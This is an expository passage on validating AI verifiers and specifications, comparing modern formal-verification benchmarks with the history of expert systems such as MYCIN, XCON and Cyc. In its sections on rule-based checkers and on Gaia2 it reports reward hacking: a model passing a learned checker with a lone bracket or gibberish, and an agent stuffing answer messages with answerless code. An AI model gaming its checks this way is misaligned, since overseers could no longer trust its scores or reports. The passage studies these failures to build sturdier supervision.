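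A proof can also be about the wrong program. If a language model writes a formal model of some code, any theorems are about the formal model. For a benchmark called SysMoBench, Claude wrote a formal model of Etcd, a widely used database that keeps copies of its data on several machines. According to Tolmach and Klaus, the result was very close to the textbook version of the algorithm that Etcd uses. It passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's actual code. Across leading language models, the formal models were nearly always grammatical, but their average score for matching the real code was about 46%.

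Tolmach and Klaus, whose firm sells verification, recommend translating code by fixed rules instead, so that correcting one rule corrects every translation that uses it. A check that takes less work is to run the program and its formal model on the same inputs and compare the results.

### How good are AI-drafted specifications?

A person who writes a specification by hand at least has to think about what each line means. When a language model drafts the specification, somebody needs another way to check whether it is right.

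The strictest test is to prove that the draft is equivalent to a specification from a human expert. *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to 161 programming exercises. Models had to write a specification in Lean, prove it equivalent to a hidden one, write the program, and prove that the program was correct. Between 71% and 87% of the specifications compiled, but the models proved fewer than 2% of them equivalent to the hidden version. No system completed all four steps on any exercise except adding two numbers.

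These results are now mainly of historical interest. The models were from 2025 or earlier and had ten minutes per exercise, and many of the drafts may have been right even though the models couldn't prove it. But the study does show why a full specification matters. One exercise in an older benchmark is to find the cheapest way to win every vote in an election. Its formal specification requires only that the cost isn't negative, doesn't exceed the total price of all the voters, and is zero in a few simple cases, so a program that always returns 0 satisfies it.

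*Verus-SpecGym* (2026) tests specifications on examples instead, which is easier to do on a large scale. It has 581 tasks from Codeforces, a programming competition site, and turns each draft specification into a program that accepts or rejects inputs and outputs. A good draft should accept valid inputs and correct outputs and reject the rest. Suppose the task is to find the first place where 20 appears in the list [10, 20, 20, 20, 30]. A draft that requires only a place containing 20 will accept the position of the last 20, so that wrong answer is a counterexample to the draft. Competitors wrote many of the test cases to break each other's programs, and these cases exposed specification mistakes that the site's official tests missed.

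The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote specifications that passed every test on 77.8% of the tasks. Other leading models did so on 51% to 58%, and they often failed on problems they could write a correct program for. The true rates are probably somewhat lower, because scores kept falling as the researchers added more tests. A language model that judged the specifications by reading them missed 26% of the failures that the tests caught.

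Mutation testing, which alters correct outputs to see whether the specification still accepts them, needs fewer prepared examples. It works well when each input has only one right answer. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026) points out, however, that a change can turn one right answer into another. If the task is to find any prime factor of 15, changing 3 to 5 produces another correct answer. A good specification will accept it, and the test will wrongly report that the specification is too weak.

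### Turning laws and policies into logic

Laws and company policies rarely come with test cases. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) describes a way to check their translation into logic without any. A language model translates a rule into logic, then back into English, then into logic again. A solver looks for a situation in which the two logical versions differ. If it proves there is none, the versions are equivalent. Otherwise, a language model tries to work out which of the three translations went wrong and repairs it.

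They used 150 rules from the Texas Transportation Code and 77 from the state's Parks and Wildlife Code. To see whether the check was useful, they had a separate model compare each original rule with its English retranslation. Rules that still failed after repairs showed 1.4 to 2.5 times as much drift in meaning as rules that passed, so failing the check is a useful warning sign.

Passing is weaker evidence. Suppose a law forbids parking near a fire hydrant unless the driver stays in the car, and the first translation drops the exception. The English retranslation will leave it out too, and the second logical version will agree with the first. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Their translations also share a fixed vocabulary for each area of law, which the researchers drafted by hand, expanded with a language model and then corrected. If that vocabulary has no term for a driver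 who stays in the car, both versions will probably omit the exception.

Developers want such translations mainly to control AI agents and chatbots. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) notes that the work of writing specifications by hand has long limited the use of formal methods, and that language models reduce this work. *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization* (2026) uses a language model to produce sample questions about a policy and their logical translations as training data. This takes little effort, but if the language model misreads the policy, the model trained on its examples could learn the same mistake.

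*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a system that blocks an agent's actions when they break rules written in Datalog, a simple logical language. The system enforces these rules exactly, but whoever or whatever translates the policy into Datalog may drop a clause, distort a condition or add a rule that the policy doesn't contain. The system therefore checks that at least one formal rule covers each relevant requirement. This check can find a forgotten requirement, but a requirement can pass it even if the rule covering it is wrong.

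### Has AI removed the elicitation problem?

The builders of expert systems spent years turning specialists' knowledge into rules. A language model can now draft hundreds of rules in an afternoon, but someone still has to decide whether they are the right ones. In *CLEVER*, people spent an average of 25 minutes writing each specification and another 15 reviewing it. If a model did all the writing and the review took no longer, the time people spend on each specification would fall by about 60%. The review might well take longer, though, because the reviewer would have no human author to question and mistakes are hard to spot in a fluent draft. *interwhen* (2026), which turns policies into checking programs, warns that inspecting these programs requires expertise and is especially hard when a policy has many rules.

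So most of the difficulty has moved from writing to review, but review has also become easier, because software can now search for cases where two drafts of a specification disagree and show them to a person in plain language. As MYCIN's builders found, experts are much better at spotting a mistake in a case than at listing everything they know. A manager who would never notice a missing clause in Datalog can say whether a customer whose parcel arrived broken should get a refund. But if every draft leaves out the same exception, comparing them won't reveal it.

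Some rules are too vague for a reviewer to judge whether a formal translation is faithful. *interwhen* gives "respond as soon as possible" as an example of a rule that is hard to check. A model can translate it as "within five minutes" or "within an hour", and both versions will compile. The company first has to decide how long its customers should wait.

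## Why did expert systems fail outside the cases their rules covered?

Even when a company has settled what its rules mean, the rules cover only the situations somebody thought of. Expert systems often did well in those situations and failed badly just outside them. In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1983) called such programs brittle, meaning that they were hard to extend beyond what their designers had in mind and usually gave no sign of having reached their limits.

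McCarthy's example was MYCIN. If a doctor told it that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it recommended two weeks of the antibiotic tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but cholera causes such severe diarrhoea that the patient would probably die first. Doctors treat the disease mainly by replacing the lost fluid. McCarthy assumed that any doctor would know this, so MYCIN could still be useful to someone who supplied the common sense it lacked.

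### What makes rules brittle?

One cause was that the rules left out relevant facts. MYCIN had terms for bacteria, symptoms, tests, drugs and treatments, but none for illness or death. Its rules went directly from the doctor's answers to a treatment, so it could not predict what would happen if a patient took penicillin, or when the patient could go home. The doctors who supplied the rules had thought about such effects, but the rules recorded only their conclusions. A rule about fluids would have fixed the advice on cholera, but not on other diseases with a similar complication.

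Rules can also interact in ways that nobody foresaw. Two of MYCIN's rules about *Bacteroides* were each reasonable, but together they counted the same laboratory results twice. A set of $n$ rules contains $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so 750 rules make about 281,000 pairs and 6,200 rules make about 19 million. In most pairs the rules never affect each other, but someone who changes a rule may not know which other rules it interacts with.

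McCarthy had a partial remedy for rules with exceptions, a form of reasoning called circumscription. In a simple version, a rule about birds looks like this:

$$\mathrm{Bird}(x) \land \neg\,\mathrm{Abnormal}(x) \rightarrow \mathrm{Flies}(x)$$

The program assumes nothing is abnormal unless its other statements imply that it is. If someone adds that penguins are abnormal, the program stops concluding that they fly, and nobody has to edit the original rule. This makes exceptions easier to add, but someone still has to think of them.

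The third cause is that the program can't detect when a case is outside its domain. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik observe in *Expert Systems* (1986) that systems like MYCIN often contain no statement of the limits of their knowledge. MYCIN did have a crude check on its vocabulary. If a doctor entered the bacterium behind Legionnaires' disease, which researchers identified too late for MYCIN to include, it displayed "unrecognized response". The cholera bacterium was on its list, so it gave its usual kind of advice. Checking whether a word is on a list is much easier than checking whether the rules cover everything important about a case.

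### XCON's upkeep

MYCIN never went into regular medical use, but XCON, which checked orders for Digital's computers, ran for years. *R1* (McDermott, 1980), titled after XCON's original name, reports that Digital's factories were already using the program regularly.

Digital then had to learn to maintain XCON. According to Polit's *R1 And Beyond*, an account from inside the company, the engineers who took over the system in 1980 didn't know the language it was written in, and they needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon. By then its 750 rules had grown to about 1,000, and a few years later there were 2,500. Digital eventually set up a training programme with a 14-week course and a nine-month apprenticeship. Polit thinks maintenance is probably the largest cost of an expert system.

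*Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that XCON had 6,200 rules by 1987 and that about half of them changed every year, or about 60 a week. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was getting harder to change. Much of the work was unavoidable because Digital kept changing its products. Wright (1993), in a paper on a similar program at AT&T, cites Digital's estimate that 40 to 50% of XCON's product knowledge changed each year, and calls keeping the rules current and consistent XCON's most serious drawback.

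At a 2018 meeting of expert-system pioneers, Edward Feigenbaum, one of the field's founders, put the cost of this maintenance at $2.7 million a year in 1987 dollars (Computer History Museum, *AI*, 2018). If about 3,100 rules changed each year, that is roughly $870 per changed rule.

XCON was still well worth the money. *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a page from a university course, reports that by 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy and was saving Digital an estimated $25 million a year. Another widely repeated estimate is $40 million. Even at the lower figure, upkeep cost only about a tenth of the savings. But the savings depended on how many computers Digital sold, and the upkeep mostly on how often its products changed. A company with equally complicated products and a hundredth of the orders might have saved $250,000 a year and faced much the same maintenance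 bill.

To contain the work, Digital began rewriting XCON in a new language called RIME, short for "R1's Implicit Made Explicit". When several rules applied at once, the old language chose between them partly by how recent the matching facts were and how many conditions each rule had. Programmers had come to rely on this to get steps in the right order, so adding a rule with more conditions could change when an existing, unedited rule ran. RIME gave rules explicit roles, such as proposing a step, rejecting a proposal or choosing between proposals, so that programmers could see more easily what a change would affect. Soloway and colleagues assessed RIME while Digital was still writing the new version, so they could judge its potential but not measure how much work it saved. Digital would also still have to update the rules as its products changed.

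Few builders had planned for this much maintenance. *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research* (Richards, 2009) explains that they expected a thorough initial analysis to produce a complete model of the expert's knowledge.

### Cyc and common sense

Douglas Lenat and Feigenbaum gave a broader explanation in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987). They argued that an intelligent program must be able to handle an unexpected situation by falling back on more general knowledge or drawing an analogy with a distant subject. Expert systems could do neither. One of Lenat's examples was a medical program that diagnoses a rusty car with measles. A person who has never studied medicine knows that cars don't get measles and that someone losing a lot of water needs to drink.

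Lenat started the Cyc project in 1984 to write down such everyday knowledge in logic, so that any program could use it. He liked to tell the story of a program that approved a car loan for an 18-year-old who had supposedly spent 20 years in the same job. The program's rules treated long employment as a good sign, and no rule compared it with the applicant's age. Cyc could detect the contradiction from the general fact that people don't have jobs before they are born.

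A collection of facts this large also has to allow for rules that conflict. Cyc's developers divided it into contexts, called microtheories, and required facts to be consistent only within each one. For example, vampires can exist in the context of *Dracula* but not in that of medicine.

In 1986 Lenat estimated that Cyc would need about 250,000 rules and 350 person-years of work. It eventually grew to some 30 million statements, after about 2,000 person-years and $200 million. Lenat had predicted that once Cyc contained enough knowledge, it would learn the rest by reading, but this never happened on the scale he expected. Cyc found some government and commercial users, including the Cleveland Clinic, which used it to help researchers search medical records. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, considers it perhaps the most significant research effort to come out of the expert-systems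 boom.

Lenat's diagnosis that expert systems lacked broad knowledge has held up better than his remedy, which was to have people write that knowledge down one fact at a time. Large language models have the breadth he wanted, but they got it from text. Senator points out that nobody has checked this knowledge for accuracy and that people can't easily inspect it inside the model.

At another session of the Computer History Museum meeting, Feigenbaum described the shift from expert systems to learned systems as a move from gold bars to gold dust. He had once wanted all of an expert's rules of good judgement in a single bar. One of his projects, on lung disease, produced about 400 rules from roughly 215 cases, each with a doctor's explanation. A learned system instead needs something like 100,000 labelled examples, each worth very little alone. Reid Smith, who had built expert systems at the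 oil-services company Schlumberger, added that in his experience nobody at the time had that many labelled examples or the computing power to use them.

### Why did the industry decline?

Companies that sold tools for building expert systems grew quickly in the early 1980s, but within about a decade most had shrunk, changed their business or been bought. The pioneers at the museum's meeting disagreed about why.

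Some blamed the difficulty of getting knowledge. In 1987, Feigenbaum asked the head of Fujitsu's laboratories what message to take back to the United States, and the reply was, "Tell them it's too hard to get the knowledge." Smith thought the commercial tools were little help with this, because customers got a program for applying rules but still had to find the rules. Lenat thought the tools were also too complicated. Customers of ART, one of the leading products, usually turned off its advanced features because they didn't understand them.

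Others blamed business and economics. Brad Allen, who worked at Inference, the company that sold ART, said government money and curious early customers had given the companies a false idea of demand. Inference was taking in a million dollars a month almost as soon as it began shipping, but many customers then decided the product was too expensive or that they could do the work themselves. Feigenbaum said the companies couldn't attract first-rate managers, and one of his own, IntelliCorp, went through five chief executives. Paul Harmon, who had published an industry newsletter, thought there had never been enough demand for large expert systems. Lenat and several others flatly disagreed.

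Hardware contributed too. Many of the tools ran on Lisp machines, expensive computers designed for Lisp, the programming language most AI researchers used. According to Senator, ordinary workstations from companies such as Sun overtook them at far lower cost. Corporate computing departments were also wary of anything unusual. When Feigenbaum tried to move IntelliCorp's software from Shell's research group into the company's main systems, the manager in charge of them thought he was crazy to suggest running Lisp there. But hardware can't be the whole explanation, because some companies sold tools for ordinary mainframes and personal computers, and Harmon recalled that their sales faded at about the same time.

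Expert systems did work in some places. Denny Brown of Teknowledge described a program that checked car dealerships' books for fraud and mismanagement. Shortly before the program's test release, a dealership's bankruptcy cost the client $8 million. The developers ran the unfinished program on the dealership's earlier accounts, and it found the problem in records from well before the bankruptcy.

Much of the technology also survived under other names. At one of Feigenbaum's tutorials in the mid-1980s, engineers from the database company Oracle said they could put expert-system rules inside their own product. Banks and government agencies later spent heavily on "business rules", often using software from the old expert-system companies. Harmon noted that these rules were easy to collect because most were already in a rulebook.

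These are recollections from thirty years later, and a founder may find it easier to blame a chief executive than the product. The meeting's moderator, Burton Grad, compared expert systems with relational databases, which became a huge industry in the same period. Database companies presumably had bad managers too, so something about expert systems must have made them harder to sell.

The technical and economic problems were probably connected. Because each system worked only in a narrow domain, each new customer needed new rules and had to keep them up to date. A company could sell XCON's rules only to Digital, whereas it could sell the same database to thousands of customers. Brittleness therefore made expert systems expensive as well as unreliable, and they paid off mainly where one organisation repeated a valuable task many times.

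### Are rule-based checkers brittle too?

A learned model can handle cases that no rule covers. Current language models, for example, will recommend fluids for cholera even though nobody wrote a rule telling them to. Learned systems can be brittle in other ways, though. *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (Cummings, 2021) describes how four stickers on a stop sign made a vision system classify it as a speed-limit sign. Cummings's broader claim, that machine learning fundamentally lacks the reasoning needed for unfamiliar situations, looks much weaker after five years of progress. But KataGo's losses to the ring attack show that even a very strong system can fail abruptly.

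When fixed rules supervise a learned model, the rules keep their limits no matter how capable the model becomes. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*, measured these limits in programs that compare a model's final answer to a math question with the known answer. They took 1,000 questions from each of four training datasets, collected answers from several models and had GPT-4o label which were right. Two people checked 200 of the labels and agreed with nearly all.

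The table gives the share of right answers that three popular checkers accepted, for answers from one strong model. The datasets get roughly harder from left to right:

| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% |
| Qwen-Math | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% |
| Hugging Face | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% |

About 99% or more of the answers that the checkers accepted were right, but the checkers also rejected between 5% and 22% of right answers. One rejected answer was 45°, where the known answer was $\pi/4$. Another was $n(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)/24$, where the known answer expressed the same quantity as a binomial coefficient.

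The Hugging Face checker also rejected more right answers from stronger models than from weaker ones. Huang and colleagues attribute this to stronger models solving harder problems, whose answers are more complicated and harder for the rules to match. If so, the rules need more work as models improve, much as XCON's rules did when Digital brought out new products. These datasets were also an easy test, because their answers are short and were mostly chosen for being easy to check. Fixed rules would probably reject more right answers in subjects such as biology, where a right answer can take many forms.

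These checkers reject correct answers written in a form their rules don't cover, whereas MYCIN gave confident advice about a disease it wasn't equipped to treat. Rejection is usually the safer mistake, but it can understate a model's ability. On the Minerva Math test, one untrained model scored 25.7% with a rule-based checker and 39.0% with GPT-4o as the judge.

A learned checker can recheck answers that fixed rules reject. With the best one that Huang and colleagues tried, the share of correct answers accepted on Skywork-OR1 rose from 88% to 98%, and about 98% of accepted answers were still correct. A general-purpose language model also helped as the second checker, even without training for the job. A model trained using the rules and this second checker averaged 58.3% on six tests, compared with 55.1% for one trained using the rules alone.

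The danger is that the model being trained learns to fool the second checker. Huang and colleagues trained a general-purpose model to check answers, which made it more accurate on their labelled examples. After about 450 steps of training another model against this checker, that model's reward jumped, but GPT-4o's assessment of its answers did not improve. The model had learned to pass by answering with a single bracket or a long string of gibberish. Some learned checkers were much harder to fool. One that gave a verdict without written reasoning accepted at most 0.4% of the wrong answers in any of six kinds of attack.

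A model in training in effect keeps altering its output until it finds one that the program checking it wrongly approves. Expert systems never faced this kind of pressure, since Digital's customers didn't keep altering their orders until XCON wrongly approved one. MYCIN also gave its advice to a doctor, who could see that the patient needed fluids, whereas a program that checks a model during training may issue millions of verdicts that nobody reads.

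Formal tools vary in how closely their upkeep resembles XCON's. The rules of chess rarely change, and Lean's developers can repair its kernel without changing what counts as a valid proof. A checker for a company's refund policy is much more like XCON, since someone has to update it whenever the policy or the products change.

A checker could also return "can't tell" instead of guessing, and pass the case to a person. This would help with an answer in an unfamiliar format or an action that no rule mentions, because the checker can detect both. It wouldn't help when a case looks ordinary but the rules leave out the important fact, so the fake doctor's note in AWS's example could still get through.

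## How were expert systems validated, and what did the tests show?

The builders of expert systems checked the rules and also ran their programs on test cases, because people reading a set of rules can easily overlook one that is missing. Verification means checking whether a system meets its specification, and validation means checking whether it does what its users need. In *Building the Right System Right*, Preece quotes the software engineer Barry Boehm, who described verification as "building the system right" and validation as "building the right system".

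For most expert systems, nobody could write a full specification to verify against. Preece gives the example of a program that plans how to load a vehicle. Developers can easily require that a load never be dangerously unbalanced, but checking that 90% of loads are within 15% of the best possible one is much harder, because nobody may know what the best load is.

### MYCIN against the specialists

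MYCIN's developers had a similar difficulty, because doctors often disagree about the best treatment. Their first evaluation, on blood infections, gave encouraging results that were hard to interpret because the test was not blinded and the specialists disagreed about how to treat the test patients. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) describes a more careful test.

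A doctor who didn't know MYCIN's rules chose ten difficult cases of meningitis, an infection around the brain and spinal cord. They included at least one viral, one fungal, one tuberculous and one bacterial case. MYCIN and eight people at Stanford prescribed drugs for each patient from the same written summary. The eight were five specialists in infectious disease, a postdoctoral fellow, a resident (a doctor still in training) and a medical student. The treatments the hospital had given made up a tenth set of prescriptions.

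Eight outside specialists who had published on meningitis then rated all 100 prescriptions. They didn't know who had written them, or that one of the prescribers was a program. They marked each prescription as equivalent to their own, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. The table counts the first two ratings as acceptable:

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases acceptable to most judges, out of 10 | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable cause |
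|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Hospital's actual treatment | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Five Stanford specialists | 34 to 50 (42.5–62.5%) | 3 to 5 | 0 or 1 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN got the highest rating, but it received only two more acceptable ratings than the best specialist. A statistical test showed that the ten prescribers weren't all equally good, which the student's low score helps explain. The test seems to have compared each prescriber's eight scores, one per judge, so it doesn't show how much the ranking would change with ten other patients. The results are good evidence that MYCIN could match specialists on difficult meningitis cases, but weak evidence that it was better.

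### When the judges disagree

On average, the judges accepted only 55.5% of the Stanford specialists' prescriptions, although three of the five specialists were qualified to be judges themselves. In one case, MYCIN and four judges prescribed penicillin alone. The other four judges rated this unacceptable because they wanted to add a second antibiotic until the laboratory had identified the organism, so MYCIN's prescription did not win a majority.

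Researchers call a trusted answer against which they can measure others a gold standard. Without one, agreement with experts can favour the wrong program. Suppose that eight judges split five to three on each of ten cases, and that neither side accepts the other's treatment. The majority is right in eight cases and wrong in two. A program that always chooses the right treatment gets

$$8 \times 5 + 2 \times 3 = 46$$

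acceptable ratings out of 80, or 57.5%. A program that always sides with the majority gets 50, or 62.5%, although it treats two patients wrongly. If developers used these ratings as a reward, training would favour the worse program.

Yu and colleagues also checked whether the drugs worked against the organism that doctors eventually identified, which is a more objective measure. But a prescriber can do well on this by giving every patient several drugs. The hospital's own doctors never missed a treatable cause, but they gave two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases, and in six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough. Unnecessary drugs can have toxic effects, which this measure doesn't count. The measure has the same weakness as the scorer that led a model to cite nearly every feature in its explanations.

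### INTERNIST-1 against the pathologists

Diagnoses can be checked more reliably than treatment recommendations, because a pathologist can often establish which disease a patient had. In *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, Miller, Pople and Myers (1982) used pathologists' diagnoses to test a much broader program than MYCIN. INTERNIST-1 covered more than 500 diseases and about 3,550 symptoms, test results and other findings, and its knowledge base had taken 15 person-years to build.

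The test used 19 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published in 1969. In each, an invited doctor discussed the patient's findings and proposed a diagnosis before the pathologist revealed the answer. INTERNIST-1 received the same findings. The patients had 43 major diagnoses between them, and a tentative diagnosis counted as correct only if the right disease was at the top of the list:

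| | INTERNIST-1 | Hospital's doctors | Invited doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and definite | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| Correct but tentative | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Missed | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Wrong diagnoses made | 11 | 13 | 13 |

INTERNIST-1 found 25 of the 43 diagnoses, almost as many as the hospital's doctors but ten fewer than the invited doctors. Its most common fault was to attribute a finding to the wrong cause. For example, it attributed one patient's low blood potassium to a brain disorder that liver disease can cause. Low potassium can contribute to that disorder, so the program should have searched for the cause of the low potassium, but it treated the finding as already explained.

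The choice of cases also helped INTERNIST-1. Miller and colleagues went through 42 cases and left out 23 because at least one major diagnosis wasn't in the knowledge base. This was reasonable for testing how well the program reasoned about diseases it covered, but a doctor with a new patient can't know in advance whether the program covers the disease. If the test had included all 42 cases, the program would have missed at least 23 more diagnoses.

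Miller and colleagues concluded that INTERNIST-1 wasn't reliable enough for clinical use. A later study, *Performance of Four Computer-Based Diagnostic Systems*, tested four commercial programs, including QMR, which grew out of INTERNIST-1. Ten experts prepared 105 difficult cases from real patients, and the programs' rates of correct diagnosis ranged from 52% to 71%.

### Checking the rules against each other

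Test cases can reveal a wrong rule only if one of the cases triggers it. Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe (1982), in *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, describe a program that looks for faults in the rules themselves. They developed it for ONCOCIN, an expert system that advised doctors at Stanford's cancer clinic on patients in trials of experimental treatments. It looks for four kinds of problem:

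- **Conflict:** two rules apply in the same situation and give different results.
- **Redundancy:** two rules apply in the same situation and give the same result.
- **Subsumption:** two rules give the same result, but one has extra conditions, so the simpler rule already covers every case where it applies.
- **Missing rules:** a situation requires a result, but no rule provides one.

The program takes all the rules that determine one quantity, such as the dose of a drug, and lists every combination of the findings they use. *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System*, an earlier version of the same article, gives an example from ONCOCIN after someone had added one rule and deleted another. The rules set the dose of the cancer drug cyclophosphamide, in milligrams per square metre of body surface. They depend on three yes-or-no findings, which make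 $2^3 = 8$ combinations:

| Blood counts high enough for a full dose? | First cycle of chemotherapy? | First cycle since major radiation? | Dose | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 250 | |
| Yes | Yes | No | Previous dose plus 50 | |
| Yes | No | Yes | 250 or the previous dose, whichever is lower | |
| Yes | No | No | Previous dose plus 50 | |
| No | Yes | Yes | Two rules: 250, reduced for low counts | Redundancy |
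| No | Yes | No | No rule | Missing rule |
| No | No | Yes | One rule: 250 or the previous dose, whichever is lower. Another: the same, reduced for low counts | Conflict |
| No | No | No | No rule | Missing rule |

All the problems affect patients with low blood counts. The conflict is serious because chemotherapy can lower the counts further, and one of the two rules doesn't account for this. Someone reading the rules one at a time could easily miss the conflict, since each looks sensible alone.

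This method becomes impractical as the number of findings grows. Twenty yes-or-no findings make $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ combinations. A computer can list them, but a doctor who spent one minute on each would need almost nine years of full-time work. ONCOCIN avoided this because its rules fell into small groups, each for one quantity and one treatment. Some rule bases don't divide this way. In *Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems*, Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh (1992) mention two of their own in which over 90% of the rules set the same quantity.

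Many of the combinations are also impossible, such as a pregnant man, so an expert has to decide which gaps matter. Suwa and colleagues regard only conflicts between rules as definite errors. Redundant rules are harmless if the system stops at the first one that applies, but they can make a system with certainty factors like MYCIN's count the same evidence twice.

### What the checkers found, and what they couldn't

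The program found rules that ONCOCIN's cancer specialist had forgotten. It also found conflicts and redundancies, which usually arose because someone had filed a rule under the wrong treatment. Once it proposed a rule for a combination of findings that made no sense, and when the team discussed why, they realised that several yes-or-no findings were really different values of a single one. The specialists found the tables much easier to read than lists of rules.

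Later tools could follow chains of rules, which let them find redundancy that comparing rules two at a time would miss. For example, if A implies B and B implies C, a third rule that A implies C is redundant. *Foundation and Application of Knowledge Base Verification*, by Preece and Shinghal, describes running a tool called COVER on five systems, including one that Bell Canada used to diagnose faults and one for planning health care in Britain. Preece reports that COVER found real and potentially serious faults in every system it checked. However, Preece and Shinghal stress that such tools find symptoms. Two rules may look redundant because their author left a condition out of one of them, and deleting the other rule would then make things worse.

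There is less evidence on how many faults these tools miss. Preece describes an experiment at the University of Minnesota in which researchers put faults into a 41-rule system for chip manufacturing. A simple rule checker found between 19% and 38% of the faults, depending on when in development the researchers introduced them. Test cases based on what the system was supposed to do found between 62% and 92%. The comparison is unfair to newer tools, because this checker compared only pairs of rules and the system was small enough to test exhaustively.

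A program that only compares rules with each other can't check whether they are medically right. No consistency check could have found MYCIN's mistake about cholera, because its rules left out fluids without contradicting each other. Similarly, if the specialist had given 2,500 instead of 250 for every dose in the table above, the program would have reported the same conflict, redundancy and gaps.

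### Why didn't doctors use MYCIN?

Yu and colleagues showed that MYCIN gave good advice when someone supplied a clear summary of the case. They left open whether doctors would accept the program, how it would affect patients, what it would cost, and what the legal implications were. For example, it was unclear whether the doctor, the hospital or the program's developers would be responsible if a doctor followed bad advice. No trial measured how much each of these obstacles mattered.

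Entering the data was a practical problem. MYCIN ran separately from the hospital's records, and *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* shows the doctor typing answers to its questions one by one. INTERNIST-1 took even more work, because users had to describe the patient in its own vocabulary of 3,550 findings. In one sample case, the user entered 50 findings as present and 15 as absent before the program asked its first question. A busy doctor who already had a reasonable idea of the diagnosis would have had little reason to do this.

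ONCOCIN's developers paid more attention to how doctors would use it. In *An Expert System for Oncology Protocol Management*, Shortliffe, Scott and colleagues describe two main parts, one that applied the rules and another, the Interviewer, that managed a fast terminal and the exchange with the doctor. The task also suited a computer better. Each trial had a written protocol that specified doses and tests, which gave the developers an agreed standard. The clinic already had to record patients' results for the trial, so entering them was less of an extra burden.

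XCON, which Digital used routinely for years, had the same advantages. A customer's order already listed the parts, and a technician could see whether they fitted together. These systems suggest that routine use depends on how well a program fits existing work as well as the quality of its advice. They don't show which advantage mattered most, since their tasks differed from MYCIN's in many ways.

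### Testing a verifier today

Developers can test a verifier by altering correct answers, much as they do with specifications. In *Gaia2*, Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) did this for a benchmark in which AI agents carry out tasks on a simulated smartphone, such as rescheduling a meeting when a friend replies. People listed the fewest actions needed to complete each task. The verifier compares the agent's actions with this list, ignoring those that only look things up. It requires an exact match for details such as which email the agent answers, and uses a language model to compare free text.

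Developers can test a verifier for both kinds of error by altering the known answers. The verifier should still accept a result if the agent messages two friends in a different order and the order doesn't matter, but it should reject a result if the agent replies to the wrong email. As Froger and colleagues point out, however, such tests cover only behaviour that developers anticipate, and the altered answers may not resemble what real agents do.

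They therefore also labelled 450 real attempts by hand. The verifier agreed with the labels 98% of the time, and 99% of the attempts it accepted were right. A language model that judged whole attempts by the same criteria agreed only 72% of the time, and 53% of the attempts it accepted were right. These figures imply that about a third of the attempts were right. If so, the language model accepted roughly a third of the wrong attempts, while the verifier accepted less than 1% of them.

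The verifier scored high partly because of the choice of tasks, which had to state the user's wishes so precisely that only one set of actions was right. The verifier even fails an agent for sending a message through a different app from the one in the known answer. Judges have little to disagree about on such tasks, so the score is weak evidence of how such a verifier would do on tasks like treating meningitis, where specialists disagree.

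Froger and colleagues found another fault only when they used an early version of the verifier as a reward. In some tasks the agent has to look something up, and the only action that counts is the message giving its answer. During training, the model learned to fill this message with increasingly complicated code that contained no answer. The language model that compared the messages could not handle the code, so the verifier accepted these messages. A check on message style prevented this in later experiments.

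A labelled set of attempts can easily miss a fault like this. If a trick appears in one answer in a thousand, the chance that it appears in none of 450 attempts is $0.999^{450}$, or about 64%. But a training run that samples 1,000 answers per step will produce it about once per step, and each success makes it more likely. Some tricks may not exist until training has built them up gradually. The growing complexity of the code suggests that this happened here.

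### What would a validated supervisor need?

A company that wants to train a customer-service model with a checker for its refund policy should first have several managers judge the same cases without seeing the checker's verdicts, and record how often they disagree. When they disagree, the company has to decide what its policy means before anyone can say whether the checker is right. The cases should include complaints that the rules don't cover, because leaving these out would make the checker look better than it is, as happened with INTERNIST-1.

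The company also needs to test the checker on many wrong replies. If the checker rejects all 450 wrong replies in a test, its false-positive rate could still be as high as about 0.7%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, the company would need to test about 3,000 wrong replies and have the checker reject them all. Even then, the result applies only to replies like those in the test, and training will change what the model writes.

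The company should also train a model against the checker in a trial run and have people read a sample of the replies that pass, even if the scores look normal. If the readers find a trick, the company can repair the checker and run the trial again. It should repeat the trial when it changes the policy or moves to a stronger model, which may find tricks the old one couldn't.

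## Which properties that matter for alignment can be formally checked?

A company that tests a model's replies learns only about replies like the ones it tested. A proof can cover every possible case, including those nobody thought to try. That would be very useful for alignment, which *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) defines as making AI meet "intended behaviour, goals, and values". But a goal or a value is much harder to write in a form that a program can check than a rule such as one against deleting files.

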